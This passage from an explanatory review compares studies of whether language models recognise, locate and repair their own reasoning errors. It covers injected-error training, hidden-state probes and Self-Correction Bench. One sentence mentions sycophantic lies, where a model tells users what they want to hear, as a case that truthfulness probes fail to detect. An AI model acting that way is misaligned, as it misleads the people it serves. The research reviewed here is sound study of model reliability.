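Wu and colleagues then checked whether some detail of the set-up caused the failure. They gave the flagging phrase and the repaired step up to twice the normal weight in the loss, and they tried more elaborate ways of choosing where to inject errors, but neither change helped. They also raised the temperature, which makes the model pick less probable tokens more often. Llama then recognised more errors but still couldn't correct them, and correction rates in general hardly changed. If the right step had been nearly as probable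 as the wrong one, the higher temperature should have produced it more often.

### Why near-complete coverage was not enough

The program that injected errors could reproduce nearly all the natural errors Wu and colleagues tested. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the injected errors didn't resemble the natural ones. For each model, they collected 100 multiplication solutions in which the clean version had miscalculated, then had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of the first wrong step in each. At least one of these matched the model's own error digit for digit in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama.

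This test is fairly lenient. There are 45 ways to get exactly one digit of a five-digit sum wrong, because each digit has nine alternatives. The program makes 12.5% of its errors in addition steps by replacing one digit at random, so each of the 45 wrong sums has at least about a 1 in 360 chance of coming up on each try, or 28 in 10,000. Near-complete coverage therefore shows little except that the models' errors were small slips of the kinds on the list.

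Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence that the program's errors match the models' own. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's, the program had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error on a single try. That chance is high given that every digit must match, probably because half of the program's addition errors are carry errors, which can occur in only a few places in each sum.

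Both measurements compare errors at a step where the model has already gone wrong, so they don't account for how often the program injects errors at such steps. That frequency may explain why coverage wasn't enough. The program picks steps at random, and a model that gets most steps right can do nearly all the steps picked. It can repair an injected error by working out the step as it normally would. But the model's own errors occur at steps where its normal approach gives the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it is an inference from their results.

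A toy example shows how large the effect could be. A four-digit multiplication takes seven steps when written out their way. Suppose that 98% of steps are easy and the model gets them right 99.9% of the time, while the other 2% are hard and it gets them right half the time. Suppose also that when it flags an error, it redoes the step with the same chance of success as before.

| | Injected errors | Model's own errors |
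|---|---|---|
| Share that fall on hard steps | 2% | 91% |
| Share repaired, once flagged | 99% | 54% |

The second column follows from how often each kind of step goes wrong. Errors on easy steps make up 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 of all steps and errors on hard steps make up 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so hard steps account for 0.01 / 0.01098 ≈ 91% of the errors. The model repairs half of the errors on hard steps and nearly all of those on easy steps.

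This imaginary model would solve about 93% of the problems, close to Qwen2.5's 92%, and its repair rates are close to Qwen2.5's 99% and 51%. The numbers were chosen to give a similar result, so the agreement doesn't confirm the explanation. But the example shows that the repair rate could fall by half even if the injected and natural errors looked exactly alike.

In the same example, the program could cover all of the model's mistakes and still give it little practice in correcting them. Suppose that when the program injects an error at a hard step, it has a 15% chance of choosing the mistake the model would make there. In 10,000 tries, it would almost certainly produce all of these mistakes. But of 1,000 errors injected in training, only about 20 would fall on hard steps, and only about three of those would be the model's own mistakes. Nearly all the rest would train the model to repair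 steps it can already do.

The example optimistically assumes a fresh attempt. In the experiment, the model decoded greedily with the wrong line still in its context. If the extra text did not affect its calculation, it would make the same error every time.

The fall in recognition may have a similar cause. A model that adds well would give 106252 a low probability where the sum is 96252, so it can catch most injected errors by flagging lines it would be unlikely to write. This shortcut fails on natural errors because the clean version wrote those lines by choosing its most probable token each time, and the error-trained version is likely to give them a high probability too. Injecting the same kinds of error only at steps the model gets wrong could test both parts of this explanation.

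Wu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the model learns one circuit for working out a step and another for checking it, but doesn't learn to use the result of the check to change its answer. This could explain why the model flags an error and then repeats it, but not why it recognises fewer natural errors.

### Whether easier checking helps

Training on injected errors did little for multiplication, and Wu and colleagues first suspected that the task was the reason. Checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, so a model that can't do it may not be able to check it either. They chose Sudoku next because it has a larger solver-verifier gap, meaning that checking a move is much easier than finding one.

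*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines such a gap by how much a model's answers improve when a checker's scores decide how much weight each one gets:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that produces answers, g is the checker that scores them, and J is the expected quality of the answers. The expression f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after weighting them by g's scores. When f and g are the same model, a positive gap means the model scores its own answers well enough that weighting them by those scores improves their expected quality.

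Such gaps appear to be common. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) finds them in Phi and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics. Its theory predicts that training might never fully close them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers a reason from computational complexity. Finding a model's most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every such problem, whereas calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

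In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the larger gap seems to have helped accuracy, which rose more on Sudoku than on multiplication for two of the three models, but it didn't help models recognise errors. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its natural errors in multiplication and only 8% in Sudoku, the opposite of what we'd expect if the difficulty of checking were the main obstacle.

Wu and colleagues call it trivial to verify a Sudoku move by checking the rules, but they also count a legal move as wrong if the cell could still hold another number. To recognize such an error, the model has to work out every number that could go in the cell, which is harder than spotting a repeated digit. Some of these moves may turn out to be right. If many of the natural errors were of this kind, a low recognition rate would be less surprising and less harmful.

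A model that can score one complete solution above another may still not be able to find the wrong step in its own. If it scores text by probability, it may not flag any individual step as wrong, because greedy decoding already picked the most probable token at every point.

### Limits of the experiment

The largest of the three models had 1.5 billion parameters, and both tasks have rigid formats, so the results may not hold for larger models or for reasoning in ordinary language. The coverage test was also limited to multiplication, although recognition fell most in Sudoku. The best evidence that recognition can fall sharply despite good coverage is therefore gemma-3's drop from 83% to 20% on multiplication.

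The clean version made the natural errors that the error-trained version had to correct, so the tested model wasn't correcting its own errors. The two versions share a base model and most of their training, so their errors are probably similar. If anything, the test may overstate how well the error-trained version corrects its own errors, because it may have learned to do some of the steps that the clean version got wrong. Those errors would be easier for it to repair than the ones it still makes.

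The test also didn't penalise a model for declaring a mistake after a correct step, as long as its next step was correct. Without a rate for these false alarms, we can't tell how much of the 94% or 100% recognition of injected errors reflects an ability to distinguish wrong steps from right ones.

Wu and colleagues write that training on injected errors "does not recover the performance of online RL", but they didn't train any of their models with RL. Their comparison relies on other work, such as SCoRe. A fair test would train the same models on the same tasks with RL, and separately with supervised learning on each model's own errors. Without the supervised run, we couldn't tell whether any advantage came from RL itself or from training on the model's own errors. RL can also start from wrong answers supplied in the prompt, which "Training and testing self-correction for unfamiliar errors"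 covers.

They considered using the model's own errors, but decided against it because it would require an accurate and efficient checker for each step, and they wanted to avoid the cost of RL. They also prompted language models to write more natural errors, but in early experiments the models often flagged the mistake in the text itself or produced errors that looked implausible.

### Artificial errors in pretraining

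In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) had much more success with injected errors. They used iGSM, a set of program-generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. Each problem defines several quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school, and asks for one of them. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so the difficulty lies in computing the quantities in a workable order.

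The most common mistake on these problems is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on. Ye and colleagues used a program to insert this mistake into solutions. At the start of each sentence, the program had a fixed probability of inserting the name of a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a marker for going back. It could do this several times before the correct sentence.

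They pretrained each model from scratch on the same number of tokens of this data, so models trained with more errors saw fewer problems. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. The table shows accuracy on problems that needed 23 operations and average accuracy over all their tests, which include a harder version of the dataset. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

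| Training | 23 operations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Errors with probability 5% | 83.9% | 93.3% |
| Errors with probability 10% | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| Errors with probability 20% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Errors with probability 50% | 93.6% | 97.5% |
| Errors with probability 50%, masked | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Correct solutions, then LoRA on 20% errors | 63.3–79.3% | 85.2–92.9% |
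| Correct solutions, then full fine-tuning on 20% errors | 88.3% | 96.9% |

The more errors Ye and colleagues injected, the better the models did, and masking the errors made little difference. The models didn't learn to make mistakes habitually. When trained with a 20% error probability, they went back to correct themselves fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The researchers point out that even in this data, a sentence is four times as likely to start correctly as with an error, so a model that favours the most probable continuation will write the correct one.

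Teaching correction after pretraining was harder. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave at best a slight improvement over the original model, and with few trainable weights it made the model much worse. Updating all the weights worked, but took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that error correction belongs in pretraining and strongly discourage teaching it by fine-tuning. This goes further than their evidence, since their own full fine-tuning succeeded. SCoRe also later improved correction in models that had already been pretrained.

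The timing and amount of training could still partly explain why Wu and colleagues got such different results. They started from finished models and trained each for 10,000 steps with four solutions per step, which is short compared with pretraining.

The kind of repair may matter more. In iGSM, a mistake is a bad choice of what to compute next, and the model can repair it by choosing something else, with perhaps several good options. In multiplication, each step has only one right result, and the model has to get it from a calculation it has just got wrong.

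In iGSM, writing the mistake down may also make it easier to notice. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to consider many candidate quantities at once before naming one, but can then focus on whether that one is ready. Writing down a wrong sum doesn't simplify the problem in the same way, because the model still has to do the addition to check it.

Ye and colleagues measured final accuracy, not the share of errors that the models corrected in their own output. Some of the improvement may come from making fewer errors, since every injected error is also an example of a quantity that isn't ready to be computed. With accuracy figures alone, it is hard to separate this effect from better correction.

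Another experiment used a cruder method that would be easier to apply to real mathematics texts. Instead of a true error, the program inserted a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution, without checking whether the model could already compute it. With a 10% probability of insertion, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly higher than with true errors at the same rate. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%, far below that of the model trained on correct solutions. Some of these "errors" were valid steps, so training on many of them probably taught the model to abandon correct steps.

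One result from Ye and colleagues resembles the gap that Wu and colleagues found. They took a model pretrained only on correct solutions and trained a small detector to predict from its internal state whether a given quantity was ready to compute. The detector was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but only about 60% of the time when the model had just made a mistake. Ye and colleagues interpret the 60% as a sign that the model often "regrets" its mistakes, because information about the error is already in its internal state. But the detector also missed about 40% of these mistakes, despite its almost perfect overall accuracy.

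This limited the detector's usefulness. When Ye and colleagues had the model rewrite any sentence the detector flagged, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised accuracy considerably more.

### Random errors in a model's internal state

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used artificial errors to help a model solve larger problems than it had trained on. The task is similar to iGSM, but the problems aren't written in words. Each problem is a network of variables, and the model has to calculate every variable's value, again modulo 23.

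The model reasons in an internal state instead of writing out its steps. This state has a place for each variable's value, and the model applies the same block of layers to it repeatedly. Each pass should work out the variables one level further into the network, and the model then converts its state into definite values before the next pass. During training, Altabaa and colleagues occasionally corrupted some of these values at random, so that the model had to correct them in a later pass.

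Trained on networks of up to 32 variables, the model solved networks of up to 128 almost perfectly. Models trained to write out their reasoning as text managed only up to about 40. But random corruption was one of several differences between the two approaches, and it may not have been essential. The best of several runs of a smaller model trained without it solved 99.98% of the test problems that were unlike those in training.

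Correction also needed a deeper model. Correction made no significant difference when the repeated block had two layers, but it worked when the block had four. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers to find and fix old errors before carrying out the current step.

Random errors were probably more useful here because of how the model was supervised. In every pass, the training loss covers all the variables the model should know by then, including those it worked out earlier. The model therefore practises producing the right value for each of them, whether or not the stored value is wrong, and doesn't first have to decide that it has made a mistake. A corrected value also replaces the wrong one, whereas a wrong line in a text stays there. Each variable has only 22 wrong values, so random corruption can easily cover them all.

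### Random and model-made errors in diffusion models

Research on diffusion language models compares artificial errors more directly with the model's own. These models start with a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps, often several at a time, rather than writing from left to right. Tokens filled in together can be inconsistent, because the model chooses each one without seeing the others. A corrector looks for tokens that seem wrong and masks them again so the model can choose again.

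One way to train self-correction is with random errors. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) replaces some of the visible tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and adds a loss term for recovering the originals. The method is simple, but a random word looks very different from a plausible mistake.

In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, then froze it and trained a small additional network to estimate whether each visible token was right. They trained two versions of this corrector that differed only in the source of the training errors. One version used random tokens, and the other used predictions that the frozen model had made when more of the text was masked, inserted into a text with more of the tokens filled in. As a further control, they regenerated randomly chosen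 tokens without a trained corrector.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of passes through the model in brackets. Filling in more tokens per step is faster but causes more errors.

| Tokens per step | No corrector | Trained on random errors | Trained on the model's errors | Tokens redone at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% (160) | 75.7% (158) | 76.7% (246) | 75.8% (338) |
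| 3 | 61.3% (52) | 63.6% (53) | 70.8% (66) | 66.6% (75) |
| 5 | 47.7% (37) | 49.4% (36) | 59.5% (40) | 51.1% (41) |

At five tokens per step, training on the model's own errors raised accuracy by 11.8 points, while training on random errors raised it by 1.7. Random errors helped more on the MBPP programming problems, though still less than the model's own errors. At four tokens per step, accuracy on MBPP was 24.6% with no corrector, 29.8% after training on random errors and 33.8% after training on the model's own.

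Redoing tokens takes extra passes, but the corrector trained on random errors used almost exactly as many passes as the model without a corrector, so it probably flagged very few tokens. Wu and colleagues' models similarly failed to recognise most natural errors. On GSM8K, redoing tokens at random gave higher accuracy than this corrector at every speed, although it took more passes.

Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage of training on the model's own errors. The corrector trained on those errors reached 70.8% in 66 passes at three tokens per step, while the one trained on random errors needed 79 passes at two tokens per step to reach 70.7%. However, Liu and colleagues used the same threshold for flagging tokens for both correctors, so a lower threshold might have helped the one trained on random errors.

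Repair works differently here than in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The corrector only has to find the error, and the frozen model then fills in the gap with more of the surrounding text available than it had the first time. The model can still keep choosing the same wrong token, and Liu and colleagues had to temporarily exclude recently redone positions to stop the corrector from masking them repeatedly.

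They also compared training the corrector alone, with the model frozen, with training the two together. Joint training changes the model's errors as the corrector learns. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 61.3% without correction, 62.6% with joint training and 63.5% when the corrector was trained alone. The difference between the two methods is too small to settle which is better in general. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) reports gains from joint training that remained when the ordinary diffusion model received twice the training budget.

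## Recognising an error and repairing it

Correcting a mistake can involve three operations: recognising that something is wrong, locating the wrong step, and replacing it with a better one. A model might recognise that its answer to 1234 × 5678 is wrong because the remainder on division by 9 doesn't fit, yet not know which line caused this. It might trace the error to the sum 106252 and then make the same mistake when it redoes the addition. If a model goes through the operations in order, then

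share repaired = P(recognise) × P(locate | recognise) × P(replace | locate).

If a model recognises an error with a probability of 80%, and the other two steps in repairing it succeed with probabilities of 50% and 40%, the model repairs 16% of its errors. Perfect recognition would raise that only to 20%. This calculation covers only deliberate correction. A model can also reach the right answer by solving the problem again from the start, without finding its mistake.

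Recognising, locating and replacing an error draw on different abilities, so there is no reason to expect them to transfer together. Recognition can rest on cues that many tasks share, such as low confidence in an answer. Locating an error means judging each step separately. Replacing a step takes the knowledge or skill that the task requires, which practice at correcting errors in another subject doesn't supply. Most of the experiments described so far can't separate all three. Wu and colleagues cut each text off right after the error, which left little to locate, and two-attempt tests grade only the final answers.

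### Repair when the location is known

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and repairing them separately. They had Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn solve problems from five tasks one step at a time, and human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution. A program did most of the marking for one task, which was to close a sequence of brackets correctly. The annotators almost always agreed. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested at finding the mistakes. It identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of cases.

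To test repair, they deleted the marked step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then rewrote the step at a higher temperature, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right, followed by how often PaLM 2 and a small trained classifier located the mistake.

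| Task | Repaired, true location | Repaired, random location | Located by PaLM 2 | Located by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 18.0% | 37.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 11.0% | 33.6% |

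Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates the model's ability to repair errors. On every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Some of these failures may be due to new mistakes later in the solution, which the model couldn't correct because it had only one chance to go back.

The procedure also made repair easier than in ordinary self-correction, because it removed the wrong step from the context. This largely prevented the model from repeating the step, whereas Qwen2.5 often repeated multiplication mistakes it had flagged. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities the model used to write the original solution. So the repair rates mostly measure how well PaLM 2 does the task on a second try.

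Backtracking to a flawed step can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, since some right answers contain flawed steps. On the object-tracking task, this happened to 6.7% of right answers even when the model was given the true location of the error. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model's accuracy would fall from 99% to 92.8%.

### Finding the wrong step

The classifier in the table was a version of PaLM 2 much smaller than Unicorn. For each task, Tyen and colleagues fine-tuned it on marked mistakes from the other four, so its scores measure transfer to an unfamiliar task. On every task except logical deduction, it located mistakes better than Unicorn did with three examples in the prompt, so some of what it learned about finding mistakes carried over. Its accuracy was still far below the 60–70% at which, in simulations, going back gained more than it lost on most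 tasks, and GPT-4 with its best prompt did better on all five.

Asking a model about each step separately doesn't solve the problem. When Tyen and colleagues did this, the models more often flagged mistakes in solutions that had none, probably because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

Later results on locating errors are mixed. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when they had a correct solution for comparison. Samanta and colleagues had more success with models checking their own work. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six reasoning benchmarks. Each model wrote its solution one self-contained thought at a time, looked for the first wrong thought, and resumed from just before it. The models located errors more reliably this way than in ordinary continuous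 reasoning, and the advantage grew with model size.

Discrete steps can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 also wrote its solutions one step at a time in the 2023 experiment. Newer models probably account for some of the difference. Samanta and colleagues' main result, a gain of 20–40% over ordinary reasoning, also depended on an outside check that identified wrong answers and determined when to stop. Without that check, the method still helped on balance, but the models' own judgments of their answers limited the gain.

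Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether a model's internal activations reveal where its reasoning fails. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They sampled continuations from many points in each failed solution to find the step after which the model almost never reached the right answer. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the activations, to find that step. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically for this task failed in all ten runs to beat a rule that guessed a late point based only on the solution's length. The activations may still encode the location, since averaging several probes beat the rule in one of two versions. The researchers suspect that their labels, based on 4 to 16 samples per point, were too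 noisy.

### A signal that the answer is wrong

Recognition looks more promising. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA in a few words and without reasoning. The model was then given each question with its own answer, output Y or N for whether that answer was correct, and answered the question again.

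A probe predicted whether the model would output Y or N from its activations at layer 30 of 62, taken at the line break immediately after the answer. Each position in the text can draw only on what comes before it, so these activations can reflect the question and the answer but not the request to check the answer, which comes next.

The probe's performance is measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. Suppose a probe gives three rejected answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two accepted answers 0.5 and 0.2. The rejected answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a probe can have a high AUROC on a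 new task and still need a different threshold for deciding what to flag.

The probe reached 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best prediction from the model's stated confidence, the probability of its answer and whether the answer was right. The gap was wider among wrong answers alone, at 0.958 against 0.715. The activations therefore largely predicted the verdict before the model was prompted for one.

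Another experiment tested whether the model uses this information. Scrambling the answer's representation left the model hardly able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing them from an otherwise intact model made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

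However, the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answers, and that verdict was often wrong. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its 1,764 wrong answers break down as follows:

| Verdict on a wrong answer | Answers | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 540 | 528 |
| Accepted | 1,224 | 328 |

About a third of the changed answers were right, whether or not the model had first rejected the old answer. Overall, the model repaired roughly one error in six. If it had rejected every wrong answer and revised with the same success, it would have repaired about one in three, twice as many, but most errors would still have remained.

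Nothing in the model's output predicted which changes would succeed. A probe trained to predict this did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.61. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o, Gemma's changes were correct 83–89% of the time. They attribute this to Gemma having answered most of these questions correctly the first time, which fits the idea that repair depends on knowing the answer.

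### Whether the signal carries over

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the "neutral" cases because the model rarely changed its answer on the rest. Then they tested each probe on the other task. The table gives the AUROCs.

| What the probe predicts | Tested on TriviaQA, trained there | Tested on TriviaQA, trained on MNLI | Tested on MNLI, trained there | Tested on MNLI, trained on TriviaQA |
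|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.986 | 0.934 | 0.868 | 0.587 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.813 | 0.573 |
| Whether changing a wrong answer succeeds | 0.621 | 0.477 | 0.862 | 0.547 |

A probe trained on MNLI predicted verdicts on TriviaQA almost as well as a probe trained on TriviaQA itself, but the TriviaQA probe performed close to chance on MNLI. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe picked up a general signal that is also present in TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features specific to trivia. If so, whether recognition transfers depends on which features the training task lets a learner rely on, as well as on what the model represents. This evidence comes from only one pair of tasks in one model.

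The signal is also less useful on MNLI than these figures may suggest. Gemma rejected 66% of its wrong answers there but also 45% of its right ones, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would wrongly reject the same right answers.

Neither "correctability" probe (last row) transferred usefully. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that successful repair depends on task-specific knowledge. The TriviaQA probe's failure is weak evidence for this, because the probe barely worked on TriviaQA itself. The MNLI probe's failure is more informative, since its score fell from 0.862 to below chance. However, a model that rejects a wrong MNLI label has only two others to choose from, so the probe may have learned which of them the model tends to pick.

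Self-correction requires a signal of whether the model's verdict is right, and that is harder to predict. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, trained probes to predict it in Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b as the models judged their own programs. For Qwen3-Coder, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed. It fell to about 0.5 when the probe was trained on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical tasks that call software libraries, or the reverse. A variant that read only the part of the activations that controls the verdict held up better across languages for Qwen3-Coder, but not for gpt-oss.

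Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program itself was correct. These transferred better between the two sets, largely by detecting problems on which the model tends to fail. Across languages, they were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem, with AUROCs of 0.58–0.64. A model could use such a signal to identify risky problems, but not to detect that a particular attempt has failed.

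Other studies of probes also disagree. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested probes across ten datasets and, on most of them, found little transfer beyond what output probabilities already predicted. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on different tasks had little in common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) counters that a general signal may exist even when a particular probe misses it. Its probes transferred across most tests of honesty but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

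Successful probes also need scrutiny. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that separated three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, entirely because the tasks had different formats. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this problem on TriviaQA by training a classifier on word frequencies and text length, which predicted verdicts only slightly better than chance (0.564).

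### Errors the model can't replace

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) argues that stronger models make fewer errors, but that the errors they do make are harder to repair. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then asked each model, in separate tests, to judge its wrong solutions and to correct them, with and without its own guess at where the error was.

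| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Flagged | Repaired | Repaired with the model's guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many errors as it flagged, presumably by solving problems again without identifying the mistake. A repair rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model recognises errors. The models' flagging rates are hard to compare because Li tested only wrong solutions, and GPT-3.5 may be more likely to call any solution wrong, even a correct one.

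The evidence that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors is thin. DeepSeek's repair rate of 16.7% comes from five repairs out of 30 errors, and its 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the other two models' rates. Three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. If a few of the 500 reference answers are wrong, they would also distort the repair rate most for the model with the fewest errors. According to the abstract, hints about the error's location hurt all the models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with the hints and five without.

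Li attributes the difference to the kinds of error the models made. According to the models' own labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's were setup errors, in which it misread the problem (44%), or errors of logic (33%). A model that misreads a problem may well mislabel the resulting error too, and Li did not check the labels against human judgements. DeepSeek's percentages also can't be based on all 30 errors, because 44% falls between 13 of 30 (43%) and 14 of 30 (47%). They would fit nine errors split four, three and two.

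A simpler explanation, which does not depend on labels, is that a model that is right 94% of the time has already solved the problems that are easy for it, so it is likely to fail again on the ones it got wrong. A weaker model's errors include more problems that it could solve on another try.

Subhnil and colleagues measured this more directly by having Qwen3 attempt the problems again from the start and from points along each failed solution. At both model sizes, more than half of the failures were on problems where the model almost never reached the right answer, even from the start. Locating the error precisely would not be enough to repair these failures. The problems were deliberately hard, so the share would be lower on easier ones.

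Failures that a model is unlikely to recover from can also be harder to recognise. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 47% of the failures where the model could still have recovered at every point they tested. It missed about 80% of the failures on problems beyond the model's ability, and 81% of the failures where one step had ruined a promising solution. A differently trained probe using the same activations ranked ruined solutions as more doubtful than recoverable ones, so what a probe detects depends on its training as well as on the model.

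A model trained to correct errors in one subject may therefore flag more errors in another but repair hardly any more, because it lacks the knowledge to fix them. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes mostly from probes and prompted models rather than models trained to correct themselves. A probe can show that the activations contain a signal, but not that training on correction traces would teach a model to act on it. Grammar correctors that detect errors without correcting them come closer to a direct test (see "Transfer to new error types, subjects and languages").

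## Errors in the model's own text and errors shown by someone else

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tried to separate these two cases by placing the same error in the user's message and, separately, in the model's own turn, then comparing how often the model went on to reach the right answer. A chat model reads a conversation as one text in which special markers show whose turn each part belongs to, so the same error can be put in either turn.

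In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. The model corrects this to 2. When the same wrong answer is at the start of the model's own turn, the model ends the turn without correcting it. The model can clearly add 1 and 1, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the second result.

### The same error in two turns

The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") contains 286 very easy questions, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school word problems with worked solutions. GPT-4.1 added a mistake to each solution, either in understanding the problem, planning the solution or carrying it out. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model made while solving them.

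Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.971. Because the blind spot depends on the ratio of the two accuracies, it can be large even when the difference between them is small. On PRM800K-SC, the same model's blind spot is 0.889, but its accuracies are 18.1% and 2.0%, only 16 points apart.

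The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The table shows their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
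| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely. Llama 4 Scout answered 97.6% of the SCLI5 questions correctly with the error in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B answered 0.4%. Stronger models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.7% on SCLI5 with the error in the user's message and 42.7% with the error in its own turn. The effect also appeared outside mathematics, where four models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and tracking swapped objects.

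However, the comparison changes both whose error it is and whether the model has to write a new reply. After a user's message, the model must reply, and it can reach the right answer by solving the problem from scratch without examining the mistake. When the error is in the model's own turn, the text has often already arrived at an answer, so the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences and therefore makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

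In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. In some conditions they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They asked for a check in every condition, so the model always had to respond, and counted how often it explicitly rejected the claim. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the copy significantly raised this rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points with the most effective of these labels. In mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when the copy was in memory. Each figure is based on only 30 problems.

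The relabelling did not make final answers more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. This suggests that part of the gap in Self-Correction Bench comes from models stopping early, and that an instruction to check might have closed some of it. Chen and colleagues' conditions also differ in more than the label, since the baseline has no second copy of the claim. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the increase to setting the copy apart with brackets or tags, without assigning it a role.

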